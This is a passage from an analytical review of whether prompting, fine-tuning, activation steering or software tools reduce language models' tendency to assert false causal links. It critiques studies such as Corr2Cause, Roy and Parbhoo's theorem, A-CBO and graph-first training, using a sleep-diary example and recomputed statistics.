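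The choice of examples may partly explain this result. Three of the five were causal, such as smoking and lung cancer, while fewer than 1% of the pairs in Munin1 are causal. The two non-causal examples (exercise and income, height and intelligence) pair variables with no obvious connection. The hard cases in this test are indirect and reversed causes, and none of the examples showed the model how to reject these.

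The test of reasoning is also weak. The prompts told the models to think step by step before answering, but both the answer form and the examples with reasoning put "Answer" before "Reasoning". A model that followed the form would have chosen its answer and then justified it. Replies were also limited to 384 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Poor results under these conditions do not show that longer reasoning, written before the answer, would fail.

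Offering three answers instead of "Yes" or "No" did not reliably help either. F1 rose for three of the four models tested this way, but only Gemma 4 31B's graph also came closer to the published one.

### Do the results apply to current models?

Gao and colleagues tested their rewordings only on text-davinci-003 and their open-ended questions only on gpt-3.5-turbo. They report GPT-4's accuracies only with the plain prompt. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 leaned most strongly towards "Yes", while text-davinci-003 was nearly balanced. Testing a nearly balanced model can show that a prompt causes causal hallucination, but it is a poor way to show that no prompt can cure it.

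Adding a few solved examples to the prompt made text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo much more likely to invent causes between events in the news. Other prompts removed or reversed text-davinci-003's bias toward seeing causes, but usually made it only slightly better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. In models with 1 or 1.5 billion weights, prompts reduced the CHR, but the models still got at least 79% of the non-causal pairs wrong.

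None of the experiments in this section used GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4. Models trained to reason at length may respond differently to changes in the prompt, especially to a request for step-by-step reasoning, because they already reason without being asked. An older comparison of answers with and without reasoning is more like comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one than testing whether adding that request to a prompt helps now.

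Recent models still respond strongly to how a request is framed. In the experiment on business figures, GPT 5.5 and the other models were far more cautious when the prompt asked about causal relationships than when it asked for advice, so a user can get a more cautious answer by asking about causes. But the experiment included no well-supported cause, so it can't show whether the same prompt would also make the models doubt a well-supported one.

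A direct test would ask a current model about the same causal and non-causal pairs with a plain prompt and a cautious one, and report its accuracy on each kind of pair under each prompt. The woman with the diary could do something similar by asking about a cause she already knows, such as the neighbours' party she heard through the wall until two. If the cautious prompt makes the model doubt that cause as well as her coffee, it has made the model more hesitant but no better at telling causes from non-causes.

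## Is there an argument that prompting cannot be enough?

Gao and colleagues give no general argument for their belief that prompts alone can't solve causal hallucination. They acknowledge that other question formats or more advanced uses of solved examples might do better. They base their belief on about 25 variations of the prompt, which can't rule out that an untried prompt would work.

Other researchers' work suggests three more general reasons why prompting might not be enough: the evidence may not contain the answer, models may not be able to tell very similar inputs apart, and written reasoning may not be able to represent a causal graph.

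### Several graphs can fit the same correlations

Suppose the woman with the diary keeps it up for 100 nights and also notes whether she worked late. Her records look like this:

| Evening | Short nights | Long nights |
|---|---|---|
| Worked late, drank coffee | 32 | 8 |
| Worked late, no coffee | 8 | 2 |
| Stopped early, drank coffee | 2 | 8 |
| Stopped early, no coffee | 8 | 32 |

She slept badly on 34 of the 50 nights with coffee and on 16 of the 50 without it, so coffee and short nights are correlated. But the correlation disappears once late work is taken into account. When she worked late, 80% of her nights were short with or without coffee, and when she stopped early, 20% were. At least two causal graphs fit these records:

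- **Chain:** coffee → late work → short night. Coffee keeps her at her desk, and the late finish shortens the night.
- **Fork:** coffee ← late work → short night. She makes coffee because she has work to finish, and the work would shorten the night anyway.

Both graphs can produce every number in the table, but they imply different results if she gave up coffee. In the chain, all her nights would become like her present nights without coffee, and short nights would fall from 50 to 32 in 100. In the fork, they would stay at 50. Neither rewording the question nor adding more nights of the same kind can show which graph is right, because the records would look the same either way.

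Graphs that imply the same correlations and independences are "Markov equivalent". Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a benchmark called Corr2Cause, described in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* They generated 6,325 different graphs with two to six variables and sorted them into 2,376 classes of equivalent graphs. Each question states the correlations and independences in words, using letters for the variables, and then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph of the class. If A is coffee, B is late work and C is a short night, "A directly causes B" is invalid because it holds in the chain but not in the fork. Invalid claims therefore include those the evidence leaves open as well as those it rules out.

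Correlations can sometimes show what causes what. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, A and B must both be causes of C. Corr2Cause states that the system has no hidden variables, but this can't be assumed for a diary.

The argument from missing information is sound, but it shows only that the woman cannot learn from her records which of two explanations is right. A model can still tell her that the records fit both, and the user can prompt it to do so. A prompt can also supply the missing information, such as the results of the coin-toss experiment with decaffeinated coffee. Fine-tuning on more records of the same kind could not identify the causal graph either, so the argument is no reason to prefer fine-tuning to prompting.

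A separate question is whether models can recognise when evidence is insufficient, and one recent result is discouraging. *SILICA* (2026) tested this on unfamiliar languages, with examples that sometimes determined the answer and sometimes left several answers possible. Models that had to reply without first writing out their reasoning answered about equally often in both cases, with a difference of at most 1.7 percentage points. Larger models abstained more often, but they were no better at distinguishing the two cases. Telling such a model to be cautious would probably just make it abstain more often in both. However, the test did not concern causes, and a model that can first write out the possible answers may do better.

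A model can also answer a causal question wrongly when it has the information it needs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose internal activity matches the causal answer that the evidence supports, while their "Yes" or "No" does not. The gap is largest when the evidence contradicts common sense. A prompt might help bring such a model's stated answer into line with its internal activity. But the paper attributes the fault to expressing the answer in words, not to one particular form of yes-or-no question, so simply rewording the question may not be enough.

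### A theorem about similar inputs

Roy and Parbhoo make a more ambitious argument in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (May 2026). They say they have proved that the failure is not a matter of data, model size or prompt engineering.

They treat a language model as a "kernel-type predictor". Such a predictor turns each input, here a question together with a possible answer, into a vector φ, which is a long list of numbers. It then scores the input by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The list of weights, w, has a length of at most B, and φ has a length of at most κ. The number δ measures how different two inputs look to the model, and it is close to 0 when their vectors point in almost the same direction. The theorem puts a ceiling on the margin, the amount by which the right answer can outscore the wrong one:

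score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

In plain words, the more alike two answers look to the model, the less strongly it can prefer one of them. The proof has two steps:

1. The margin equals the inner product of w with the difference between the two vectors. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the margin is at most B times the distance between the vectors.
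2. If the vectors have lengths a and b, the square of that distance is at most (a − b)² + 2δab. When the lengths are equal, the first term is zero, and the distance is at most κ√(2δ).

With B and κ both equal to 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a margin of at most 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows at most 0.02. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ is inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables in the puzzle. Doubling the variables would then halve the largest possible margin.

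The published proof drops the term (a − b)² without assuming that the lengths are equal. If one vector points the same way as the other but is half as long, δ is 0 and the theorem's upper bound on the margin is 0, but the margin can be as large as Bκ/2. This gap is probably easy to fix, since two nearly identical texts should have vectors of nearly equal length.

Showing that the theorem implies a failure of causal judgement is harder, because a model can have a small margin and still answer correctly. If it always outputs the higher-scoring answer, it needs only a margin above zero, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

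The argument also does not depend on causes. Roy and Parbhoo derive the similarity from the share of text that two inputs have in common, and here the inputs are one long question followed by two different answers. The same is true of any long document followed by a yes-or-no question. By this reasoning, a model should get steadily worse at telling whether a contract mentions Belgium as the contract gets longer, whatever the contract says.

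The assumptions also leave out much of what a prompt can do. The kernel description fits "lazy" training, in which a network hardly changes how it represents its inputs. Roy and Parbhoo accept that the limit might not apply to a network that learns new representations. They rely on earlier work that describes in-context learning as approximately kernel regression, a method that predicts an answer from the answers to similar examples. That is a reasonable model of a prompt full of solved examples, but it is less clear whether the model fits a prompt that sets out a procedure.

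Roy and Parbhoo give little attention to long written reasoning. The estimate of δ assumes that a right and a wrong chain of reasoning differ only in the last step, but a model that works through a puzzle pair by pair can go wrong much earlier. The two chains would then have less in common, δ would be larger, and the ceiling would be higher. Roy and Parbhoo say that breaking a puzzle into smaller prompts is subject to the same ceiling, but they don't prove it for long written reasoning.

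Even if the theorem held for every real model, it would not be a reason to treat prompting and training differently. It covers in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The paper's main example, the chain and the fork, doesn't illustrate the theorem either. The two are Markov equivalent, as the 100 nights show. Roy and Parbhoo say they aren't, but treat them as equivalent in a figure and an appendix. They also say the two produce identical descriptions but require opposite labels, whereas Corr2Cause gives a claim about them only one label. No predictor could use correlations alone to tell the chain from the fork, so the example illustrates the argument from missing information instead.

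### The proposed escape still prompts the model

Roy and Parbhoo propose a way around their limit called Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO). It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the final decision to an outside program:

1. The model reads the correlations and proposes eight candidate graphs. The program gives them equal probabilities.
2. The program finds the question about an intervention that would best separate the candidates, such as whether the nights would change if someone set the amount of coffee.
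3. The model answers the question three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and that of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times. If only the chain and the fork are left, at 50% each, one "Yes" to the question about coffee raises the chain's probability to 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%.

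For the woman with the diary, this procedure is circular. She wants to know whether giving up coffee would change her nights, and step 3 puts that same question to the model. She can't work out the answer from her 100 nights of records. The method's guarantee assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time, which amounts to assuming the missing information. A model may have learned in training that coffee disturbs sleep, but it can't have learned anything similar about variables called A and B. Repeating the question doesn't provide independent evidence the way repeating an experiment would.

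The theory that smaller questions avoid this problem also has gaps. They still include the full list of correlations and end in "yes" or "no", so by the paper's own estimate of similarity they should be as hard to answer as the original. Roy and Parbhoo state that the answers to them stay clearly separated, but their proof only reapplies the upper bound on the margin, which can't show that the margin is large.

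They also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to find the right one of n graphs, when the model answers wrongly with probability η:

rounds = log n / log((1 − η)/η), rounded up

For eight graphs and a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives one round, with a claimed success rate of at least 92%. But one yes-or-no answer can only divide eight graphs into two groups, so identifying a single graph takes at least three answers.

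The measured results are better than the theory. On Corr2Cause, GLM-5.1, an open model, had an F1 of 34.2% when asked directly and 93.2% with A-CBO. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 26.8% to 72.6%. A version fine-tuned on more than 200,000 of the benchmark's own examples scored 92.0%. If the gains hold up, they are evidence that a model can do much better without changes to its weights, but they don't show that prompting alone is enough, because the program chooses the questions and the final graph.

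It is also unclear why choosing one graph works so well on this benchmark, because a program that chose the chain would accept "A directly causes B", which Corr2Cause marks as invalid.

Roy and Parbhoo also built a larger test, with 18,000 questions involving 7 to 24 variables. They compared A-CBO with RoBERTa-Large, a small model that they trained on similar puzzles.

| Method | All sizes | 7–10 variables | 21–24 variables |
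|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, supervised fine-tuning | 52.2% | 69.7% | 35.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DPO | 58.0% | 73.0% | 42.9% |
| GLM-5.1 with A-CBO | 86.0% | 91.4% | 79.8% |

The claim in every one of these questions is invalid, so always answering "No" would score 100%. A-CBO produced far fewer false positives than the trained models, but the test can't show whether A-CBO is better at telling valid claims from invalid ones or just answers "No" more often.

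The fine-tuned model's decline may have a simpler explanation than the theorem. In the larger dataset the questions come from, the share of valid claims rises from 16% at 7 variables to 46% at 18 and above. A model trained on that mix would learn to answer "Yes" more often on larger puzzles, which is always wrong on this test.

### Can written reasoning represent a causal graph?

Li and colleagues, who trained models to draw a causal graph before answering, make a different case against prompting. They argue that chain of thought links pieces of text when it should link variables. They write that a line or a tree of steps "cannot adequately represent" one variable with several effects or several causes that act together.

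A sequence of words can describe a structure that isn't a sequence. For example, "Deadline → coffee; deadline → short night; noise → short night" describes a variable with two effects and an effect with two causes, and a program could rebuild the graph from it exactly. The models that Li and colleagues trained also write their graphs as text, listing the variables and then the arrows, so their method relies on an ability that they argue written reasoning lacks.

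Their own comparison shows that prompted models can also write fairly good causal graphs without the training, though the training improved them. They asked four open models for causal graphs before and after the training, and GPT-4o-mini graded the results on a scale up to 10. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 8.49 before training and 9.56 after. The average for a reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, went from 8.97 to 9.17.

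Writing the graph down can also improve the answers. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had Qwen3-32B turn each Corr2Cause puzzle into a list of variables and links before judging the claim, and its F1 rose from 32.7% to 48.3%. The model got better at telling valid claims from invalid ones, but it also became more likely to answer "Yes". The paper's figures imply that it accepted 118 of the 180 valid claims, up from 61, and 191 of the 982 invalid ones, up from 132. This rise in false positives contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that the method substantially reduced them.

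Li and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that a prompt gives the model no training signal. If a model has learned that A causes B when in fact B causes A, the same error can return in the next conversation. A model that can write a causal graph may still draw the wrong one or use it badly. On CLADDER, a benchmark of causal questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9% with a prompt that led it through a series of causal sub-questions, slightly below its 67.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These points give reason to expect that some prompts will fail, but they don't prove that all prompts must.

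### Prompts that follow an algorithm

The best evidence against a general limit comes from prompts that tell a model how to solve Corr2Cause. Statisticians already have a method for such puzzles, the PC algorithm:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once others are taken into account.
3. Find every variable C with lines to both A and B, where A and B have no line between them. If C was not among the variables that made A and B independent, draw arrows from both into C.
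4. Add any further arrows that the earlier ones force.
5. Leave the remaining lines without a direction.

For both the chain and the fork, the algorithm links coffee to late work and late work to a short night, but gives neither link a direction. The claim "Coffee directly causes late work" therefore fails. So a model that follows the procedure correctly won't name a cause when the correlations don't determine one.

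*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits this procedure into eight sub-questions. Each comes with a few solved examples and only the earlier answers it needs. On all five models tested, including GPT-4-turbo and Google's PaLM 2, this method had a higher F1 than the five other kinds of prompt. PaLM 2's F1 rose from 30% with solved examples that included reasoning to 64% with the sub-questions.

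Only about 15% of the claims in the tests by Jin and colleagues are valid, so always answering "No" gave an accuracy of 84.8% but an F1 of zero. A model that accepted every claim had an F1 of 26.4%, and GPT-4's was only slightly higher, at 29.1%.

PaLM 2's accuracy with the eight sub-questions was 88.7%. That figure and its F1 score imply that it accepted about 66% of the valid claims and only 7% of the invalid ones. It was almost always right on puzzles with up to four variables and did worse with five or six. Roy and Parbhoo would predict that decline, but longer puzzles also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

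In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) used four prompts instead of eight, with models trained to reason at length. They used one prompt to get the lines, one to get the arrows that meet at a common effect, one to get the remaining arrows, and one to get the verdict. Between prompts, a small program put each answer into a standard format, but the model made every decision about the graph. For comparison, they also tried a single prompt that described the whole algorithm.

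The table adds d′ and the accuracy on each kind of claim, both calculated from the precision, recall and overall accuracy in the papers.

| Model and prompt | Valid claims right | Invalid claims right | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 47.7% | 67.6% | 29.1% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain | 33.9% | 86.6% | 32.7% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, graph first | 65.6% | 80.5% | 48.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, one prompt | 86.5% | 67.8% | 48.6% | 1.6 |
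| DeepSeek-R1 70B, four prompts | 78.6% | 88.8% | 65.3% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 81.8% | 86.8% | 64.6% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 87.7% | 94.3% | 79.8% | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 62.8% | 95.1% | 66.3% | 2.0 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 77.8% | 98.6% | 83.8% | 3.0 |

The four prompts raised accuracy on both valid and invalid claims for OpenAI's o3-mini and the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which meets the standard Gao and colleagues set for a real improvement. With the prompts, o3-mini's false positives fell from 48 to 14, and it correctly identified 27 more valid claims. Moving its threshold for accepting a claim could not have done both. The smaller DeepSeek model, with 70 billion weights, became better at distinguishing valid from invalid claims overall but missed more of the valid ones than before.

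The improvement required more computation, with o3-mini going from about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens per puzzle and DeepSeek-R1 from about 8,000 to more than 25,000. Some of the gain may come from this extra reasoning rather than from the way the prompts divide the task. Corr2Cause has also been public since 2023, so the models may have seen its puzzles in training. That could inflate all their scores but would not easily explain why the same model did better with four prompts than with one.

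Roy and Parbhoo conclude from the low scores of models asked directly that raw ability can't solve the task. That is doubtful, because o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about twice GLM-5.1's 34.2% with a single prompt. Their results suggest that much depends on whether the prompt describes a method.

Fine-tuning did not always give a more dependable skill. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa-Large on Corr2Cause and obtained an F1 of 94.7%, but it fell to 67.9% when they renamed the variables and to 55.5% when they reworded the claims without changing their meaning. Prompting with the eight sub-questions was less sensitive to such changes. Sgouritsa and colleagues found that PaLM 2's score did not drop when the prompt's examples used different variable names from the test, and dropped only slightly when they used different wording. Their check differed somewhat from Jin and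 colleagues' because it changed the prompt rather than the test questions.

### From puzzles to the news

These results show that a prompt can improve a model's causal judgement on both kinds of question, but they don't establish this for events in the news, where Gao and colleagues found most of the problems.

A Corr2Cause puzzle states everything the model needs, rules out hidden variables and has one correct answer, which a short program can compute. The prompts work by telling the model what that program would do. The sentence about the Detroit gunman contains no correlations, only two single events: he walked in and he fled. A reader has to judge from general knowledge and the wording whether the first explains the second. No equivalent of the PC algorithm exists for this, and annotators who follow different rules give different answers.

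The models also started with a different problem. On news sentences, GPT-4 distinguished causal from non-causal pairs fairly well but said "Yes" too readily. On Corr2Cause, it leaned towards "No" by about 20 percentage points and could hardly tell valid claims from invalid ones. The step-by-step prompts mostly supplied a skill the models lacked rather than curbing a bias. The closest parallel to causal hallucination in the table is the 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which leaned towards "Yes" when given a single prompt. The four prompts cut its false-positive rate from 32% to 11%.

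Sgouritsa and colleagues tried their prompts on two everyday stories, and PaLM 2 got both right, although all the solved examples used letters. Two stories are too few to support a conclusion. Sgouritsa and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether a model followed the steps or used what it already knew about the subject. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested only Corr2Cause and leave other tests to future work.

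The 100-night diary falls between the puzzles and the news. A model could count the nights, check which correlations disappear, and report that the chain and the fork both fit. But it would first have to decide from a limited record whether two things are independent, which is information that Corr2Cause provides. It would also have to allow for causes that the woman never wrote down, such as the neighbours' parties. The PC algorithm assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, so a prompt that applied it to the diary without warning about this assumption could itself lead the model to report a cause that isn't there.

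For news sentences, a prompt could replace the algorithm with the annotators' rules, posed as three questions in order. Do the two words name separate events? Does the earlier event help explain the later one? Does some event in between explain it better? The last question would give grounds for answering "No" about the gunman. This would work only if the model could answer each question reliably, and text-davinci-003 could not reliably answer the counterfactual question from Gao and colleagues.

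## What reduces it besides prompting?

Fine-tuning nearly removed the bias towards answering "Yes" in two very small models and made one of them clearly better at distinguishing causal pairs from non-causal ones. Other researchers have altered a model's internal activity while it writes, or had a program do the statistics. Some of these methods improve the model's judgement, while others only make it more cautious. Without better data, none of them would let a model determine whether coffee shortens one woman's sleep.

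### Training on written-out reasoning

Zhao and Yan fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on news sentences from EventStoryLine, each accompanied by reasoning about a pair of events. They produced the reasoning with larger models:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large reasoning model, wrote two long sample answers, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair.
2. Llama 3.1 8B received these as examples and wrote similar reasoning for the training pairs. Zhao and Yan kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
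3. The small model rewrote each surviving text in its own words. If the new version ended in a wrong answer, they kept the original.
4. They fine-tuned the small model on the results in a single pass, using a method called LoRA that trains a small set of added weights.

The rewriting is meant to make the training texts more like what the small model would write unaided. Longer reasoning also seemed to help. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, reasoning that averaged 242 tokens lowered the CHR to 60, and reasoning that averaged 482 tokens lowered it to 31. But different models wrote the short and long texts, so something other than length may explain the difference.

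The main experiment had five rounds of training, each followed by a test on news topics the model had not trained on. The table shows the CHR and mean accuracy that Zhao and Yan report, and the other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model and training | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | Mean accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 94.7% | 11.2% | +83.5 | 53.0% | 0.4 |
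| Yes-or-no labels only | 90.1% | 23.4% | +66.7 | 56.7% | 0.6 |
| Reasoning, not rewritten | 68.2% | 44.8% | +23.4 | 56.5% | 0.3 |
| Reasoning, rewritten | 69.1% | 62.9% | +6.3 | 66.0% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 93.8% | 17.4% | +76.4 | 55.6% | 0.6 |
| Yes-or-no labels only | 84.0% | 27.4% | +56.6 | 55.7% | 0.4 |
| Reasoning, not rewritten | 64.1% | 46.9% | +17.1 | 55.5% | 0.3 |
| Reasoning, rewritten | 68.0% | 58.9% | +9.1 | 63.4% | 0.7 |

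For Qwen without rewriting, the paper reports a CHR of 30.39 in its text and 23.39 in its results table. The figure above comes from the table, and d′ would be about the same with either value.

Even with a CHR of 6, Qwen called 37.1% of the non-causal pairs causal, down from 88.8%, and it missed 31% of the real causes, up from 5%. Most of the fall in false positives came from a higher threshold for calling a pair causal. If the threshold had risen by the same amount but Qwen had become no better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones, its false-positive rate would still have dropped to about 45%.

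The training looks more effective when judged by mean accuracy. With its original d′ of 0.4, Qwen could have reached 58% with a threshold halfway between the two kinds of pair. So about 5 of the 13 points it gained came from moving the threshold and about 8 from better discrimination. Llama gained 8 points, about 6 of them from moving the threshold.

Without the rewriting, both models asserted far fewer false causes after training, but their d′ was lower than before any training, meaning they had become more cautious but worse at telling true causes from false ones. Zhao and Yan attribute the benefit of rewriting to a smaller gap between the training texts and the model's own style, which they measure by perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text. For Qwen, perplexity fell only from 3.23 to 3.18, which seems a small change to produce such a large effect.

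Training on labels alone did little here, but Zhao and Yan's single pass with a few added weights may have been too little training for labels to work. In Gao and colleagues' tests, BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on labels reached a d′ of 1.2 and 1.3 on EventStoryLine, well above either of the two models here, even though BERT and RoBERTa are smaller.

Step 2 introduced another weakness. Llama 3.1 8B has a strong bias towards answering "Yes", so it often reached the wrong answer on non-causal pairs, and Zhao and Yan discarded its reasoning when it did. A comparison of their training and test sets shows that about 84% of the causal pairs remained, but only 43% of the non-causal ones. The small models were therefore trained on the non-causal pairs that a model with the same bias could already classify correctly, and on few of the harder ones.

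Zhao and Yan tested the method only on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The result may not carry over to a model like GPT-4, whose main problem on these sentences was a low threshold. Correcting that might not require long reasoning.

### Does the training carry over?

To find out whether the models had learned only the habits of EventStoryLine's annotators, Zhao and Yan tested the versions from the first round of training on other material. The table shows false-positive rates and d′ before and after training.

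| Test | Qwen, false positives | Qwen, d′ | Llama, false positives | Llama, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank | 91% → 39% | 0.2 → 0.9 | 88% → 41% | −0.3 → 0.6 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 90% → 41% | 0.4 → 0.8 | 86% → 41% | 0.1 → 0.7 |
| EventStoryLine, events in different sentences | 67% → 31% | 0.7 → 1.0 | 95% → 43% | 0.5 → 0.5 |

The gains on Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE are good evidence that the training generalizes, because those datasets define a cause differently. The negative d′ for the untrained Llama probably reflects unusable replies, which would exaggerate its improvement. The test across sentences used all the available causal pairs in EventStoryLine, so it appears to include news reports whose individual sentences the models had trained on, which makes it less independent than it looks.

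Even a large drop in false positives leaves a model of little use for extracting causes from news. On Causal-TimeBank, where 3.9% of pairs are causal, about 7% of the pairs that the trained Qwen labels causal would be causal, compared with 4% for the untrained Qwen.

Zhao and Yan also added a false hint to each question, telling the model that a causal pair had no causal relationship or that a non-causal pair had one. Qwen's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 64.2% on causal pairs and from 62.9% to 62.0% on non-causal pairs, and Llama's results changed by similar amounts. Zhao and Yan conclude that the trained models are robust.

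The untrained models were not given the hints, so the resistance may not come from the training. True hints were not tested either. A model that has learned to ignore causal claims in the prompt might also ignore a user who reports an experimental result.

Other kinds of training may suit larger models better. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights on questions about probabilities in a causal graph. Reinforcement learning carried over better to other questions, but only for some combinations of model size and training material, and only if the model was already fairly competent. The questions test calculation within a graph, so the results don't show whether the same training would stop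 a model from inventing causal links.

### Training a model to draw the graph first

Li and colleagues built the training data for their graph-first method, CDCR-SFT, from CLADDER, a set of questions about cause and effect in small invented worlds. In one question, a husband and wife may each set an alarm clock, and the husband's choice affects the wife's. The task is to work out whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, not counting his influence through his wife.

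When he does not set the alarm, she sets it 74% of the time. If she has set it, his setting it too raises the chance of ringing from 54% to 86%. If she has not, it raises the chance from 8% to 41%. His direct effect is therefore

0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) = 0.32

and the answer is "Yes". Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 such questions with the correct graph in formal notation, and had it write out the variables, the arrows, the reasoning and the answer. They compared each answer with CLADDER's key and obtained 6,357 checked examples. Shuffling the order of variables and arrows turned these into 25,368. The next table compares the method with the best of five prompting methods for each model, and with fine-tuning on questions and answers alone. Each cell gives the three accuracies in that order.

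| Model | CLADDER | WIQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 / 87.3 / 95.3 | 52.4 / 49.1 / 55.7 | 51.7 / 45.0 / 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 / 74.9 / 92.4 | 52.8 / 51.9 / 55.7 | 48.3 / 43.7 / 48.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3 / 69.6 / 72.5 | 33.5 / 42.9 / 50.0 | 47.0 / 42.1 / 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 / 67.6 / 92.8 | 41.5 / 38.7 / 44.8 | 46.9 / 49.1 / 51.7 |

On CLADDER the gains are large, and the trained Llama slightly exceeded the 94.8% reported for people. As in Zhao and Yan's experiment, the models learned more from written-out reasoning than from answers alone. But CLADDER measures a different skill from the one needed to avoid causal hallucination. The question about the alarm states which variables affect which and rules out unmentioned causes, so a model only has to copy the graph and calculate. Answering "No" would have meant only that the husband's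 effect on the alarm was not positive, and the two could still have been connected.

WIQA comes closer, since it asks how a change would affect a process described in a text. Some of its questions involve changes that have no effect, and these would have shown whether the models invent causes, but Li and colleagues left them out as irrelevant to causal reasoning. They used 212 questions and put the margin of error at 7 percentage points. Only Baichuan2 improved by more than that.

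The abstract's 10% improvement on HaluEval, the general hallucination test, also shrinks to between 0.2 and 4.9 percentage points when the comparison is with the best prompt for each model. The trained models scored 49% to 55%, which is close to guessing. CDCR-SFT clearly teaches models to calculate from a graph they are given, but no one has tested whether it makes them less likely to draw a causal arrow that shouldn't be there.

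### Steering the model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's answers without training it or rewording the question. Mai and colleagues did this on their ambiguous stories with three small open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to details of the story, others to language about weighing evidence.

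They first recorded how the features changed when the prompt included a reminder to consider alternative explanations. The reminder strengthened the features for analysis and weakened those for story details. Mai and colleagues then removed the reminder and imitated its effect by adding the ten largest changes to the model's internal state, h, as it wrote:

h′ = h + α Σ Δsₖwₖ

Δsₖ is how much the reminder changed feature k on average, wₖ is the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to that feature, and α sets the strength of the steering. With α at 0.001, steering lowered Llama 3 8B's rating of the ambiguous stories from 5.94 to 4.48, where 4 means "uncertain". The reminder lowered it only to 4.90. The reminder worked better than steering in the other two models. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's rating to 3.80, compared with 4.04 for steering, and the DeepSeek model's to 3.44, compared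 with 3.80.

GPT-5 graded the steered replies, and their quality changed by about 5%. Stronger steering cost much more, as the results for Llama show:

| Strength (α) | Rating of the ambiguous stories | Unusable replies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.94 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.89 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 4.80 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 4.48 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 4.06 | 32 |

The setting that brought Llama closest to "uncertain" ruined almost a third of its replies. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls this kind of intervention controlled damage, which makes a model less useful in production but can still help researchers understand it.

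The control tests cast doubt on whether the effect is specific to the selected features. Steering with ten randomly chosen features lowered Llama's rating to 5.31, a drop more than two fifths as large as the one the selected features produced. Steering with the random features still applied whatever change the reminder had caused in them, which may explain part of this drop. Reversing the selected features should have made the model rate connections as stronger, but its rating barely moved, to 5.98, and 37 replies were unusable.

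As with the reminder, the results show only that steering makes answers more cautious, because Mai and colleagues did not test it on the versions of the stories with direct evidence for or against a link.

### Leaving the calculation to software

A chat model can also write a program to compute the answer. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, combined a prompt with DoWhy, a free software library for estimating causal effects. They gave GPT-4o a CLADDER question with three sample programs, and it wrote its own program. A computer ran that program and returned an estimate, which GPT-4o used to answer "Yes" or "No".

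They used 1,000 ordinary questions and two altered versions of each, one with unrelated nouns and one with invented words. Counterfactual questions improved most.

| Method with GPT-4o | All questions | Counterfactual questions, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.0% | 70.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 83.2% | 71.1% |
| Six-step causal prompt | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| Program using DoWhy | 90.8% | 92.5% |

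With DoWhy, GPT-4o also beat the reasoning models o3-mini (86.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (88.1%), which answered without tools. Some of the gain may have come from the prompt rather than the software, because the prompt also included a warning about a common confusion between two kinds of probability. On the simplest ordinary questions, which are only about associations, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.6%.

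GPT-4o has to supply the causal graph because the software does not determine what causes what. Shrestha and colleagues sorted a sample of errors and traced 10 to a wrong graph, 37 to calling the wrong function, and 13 to code that would not run.

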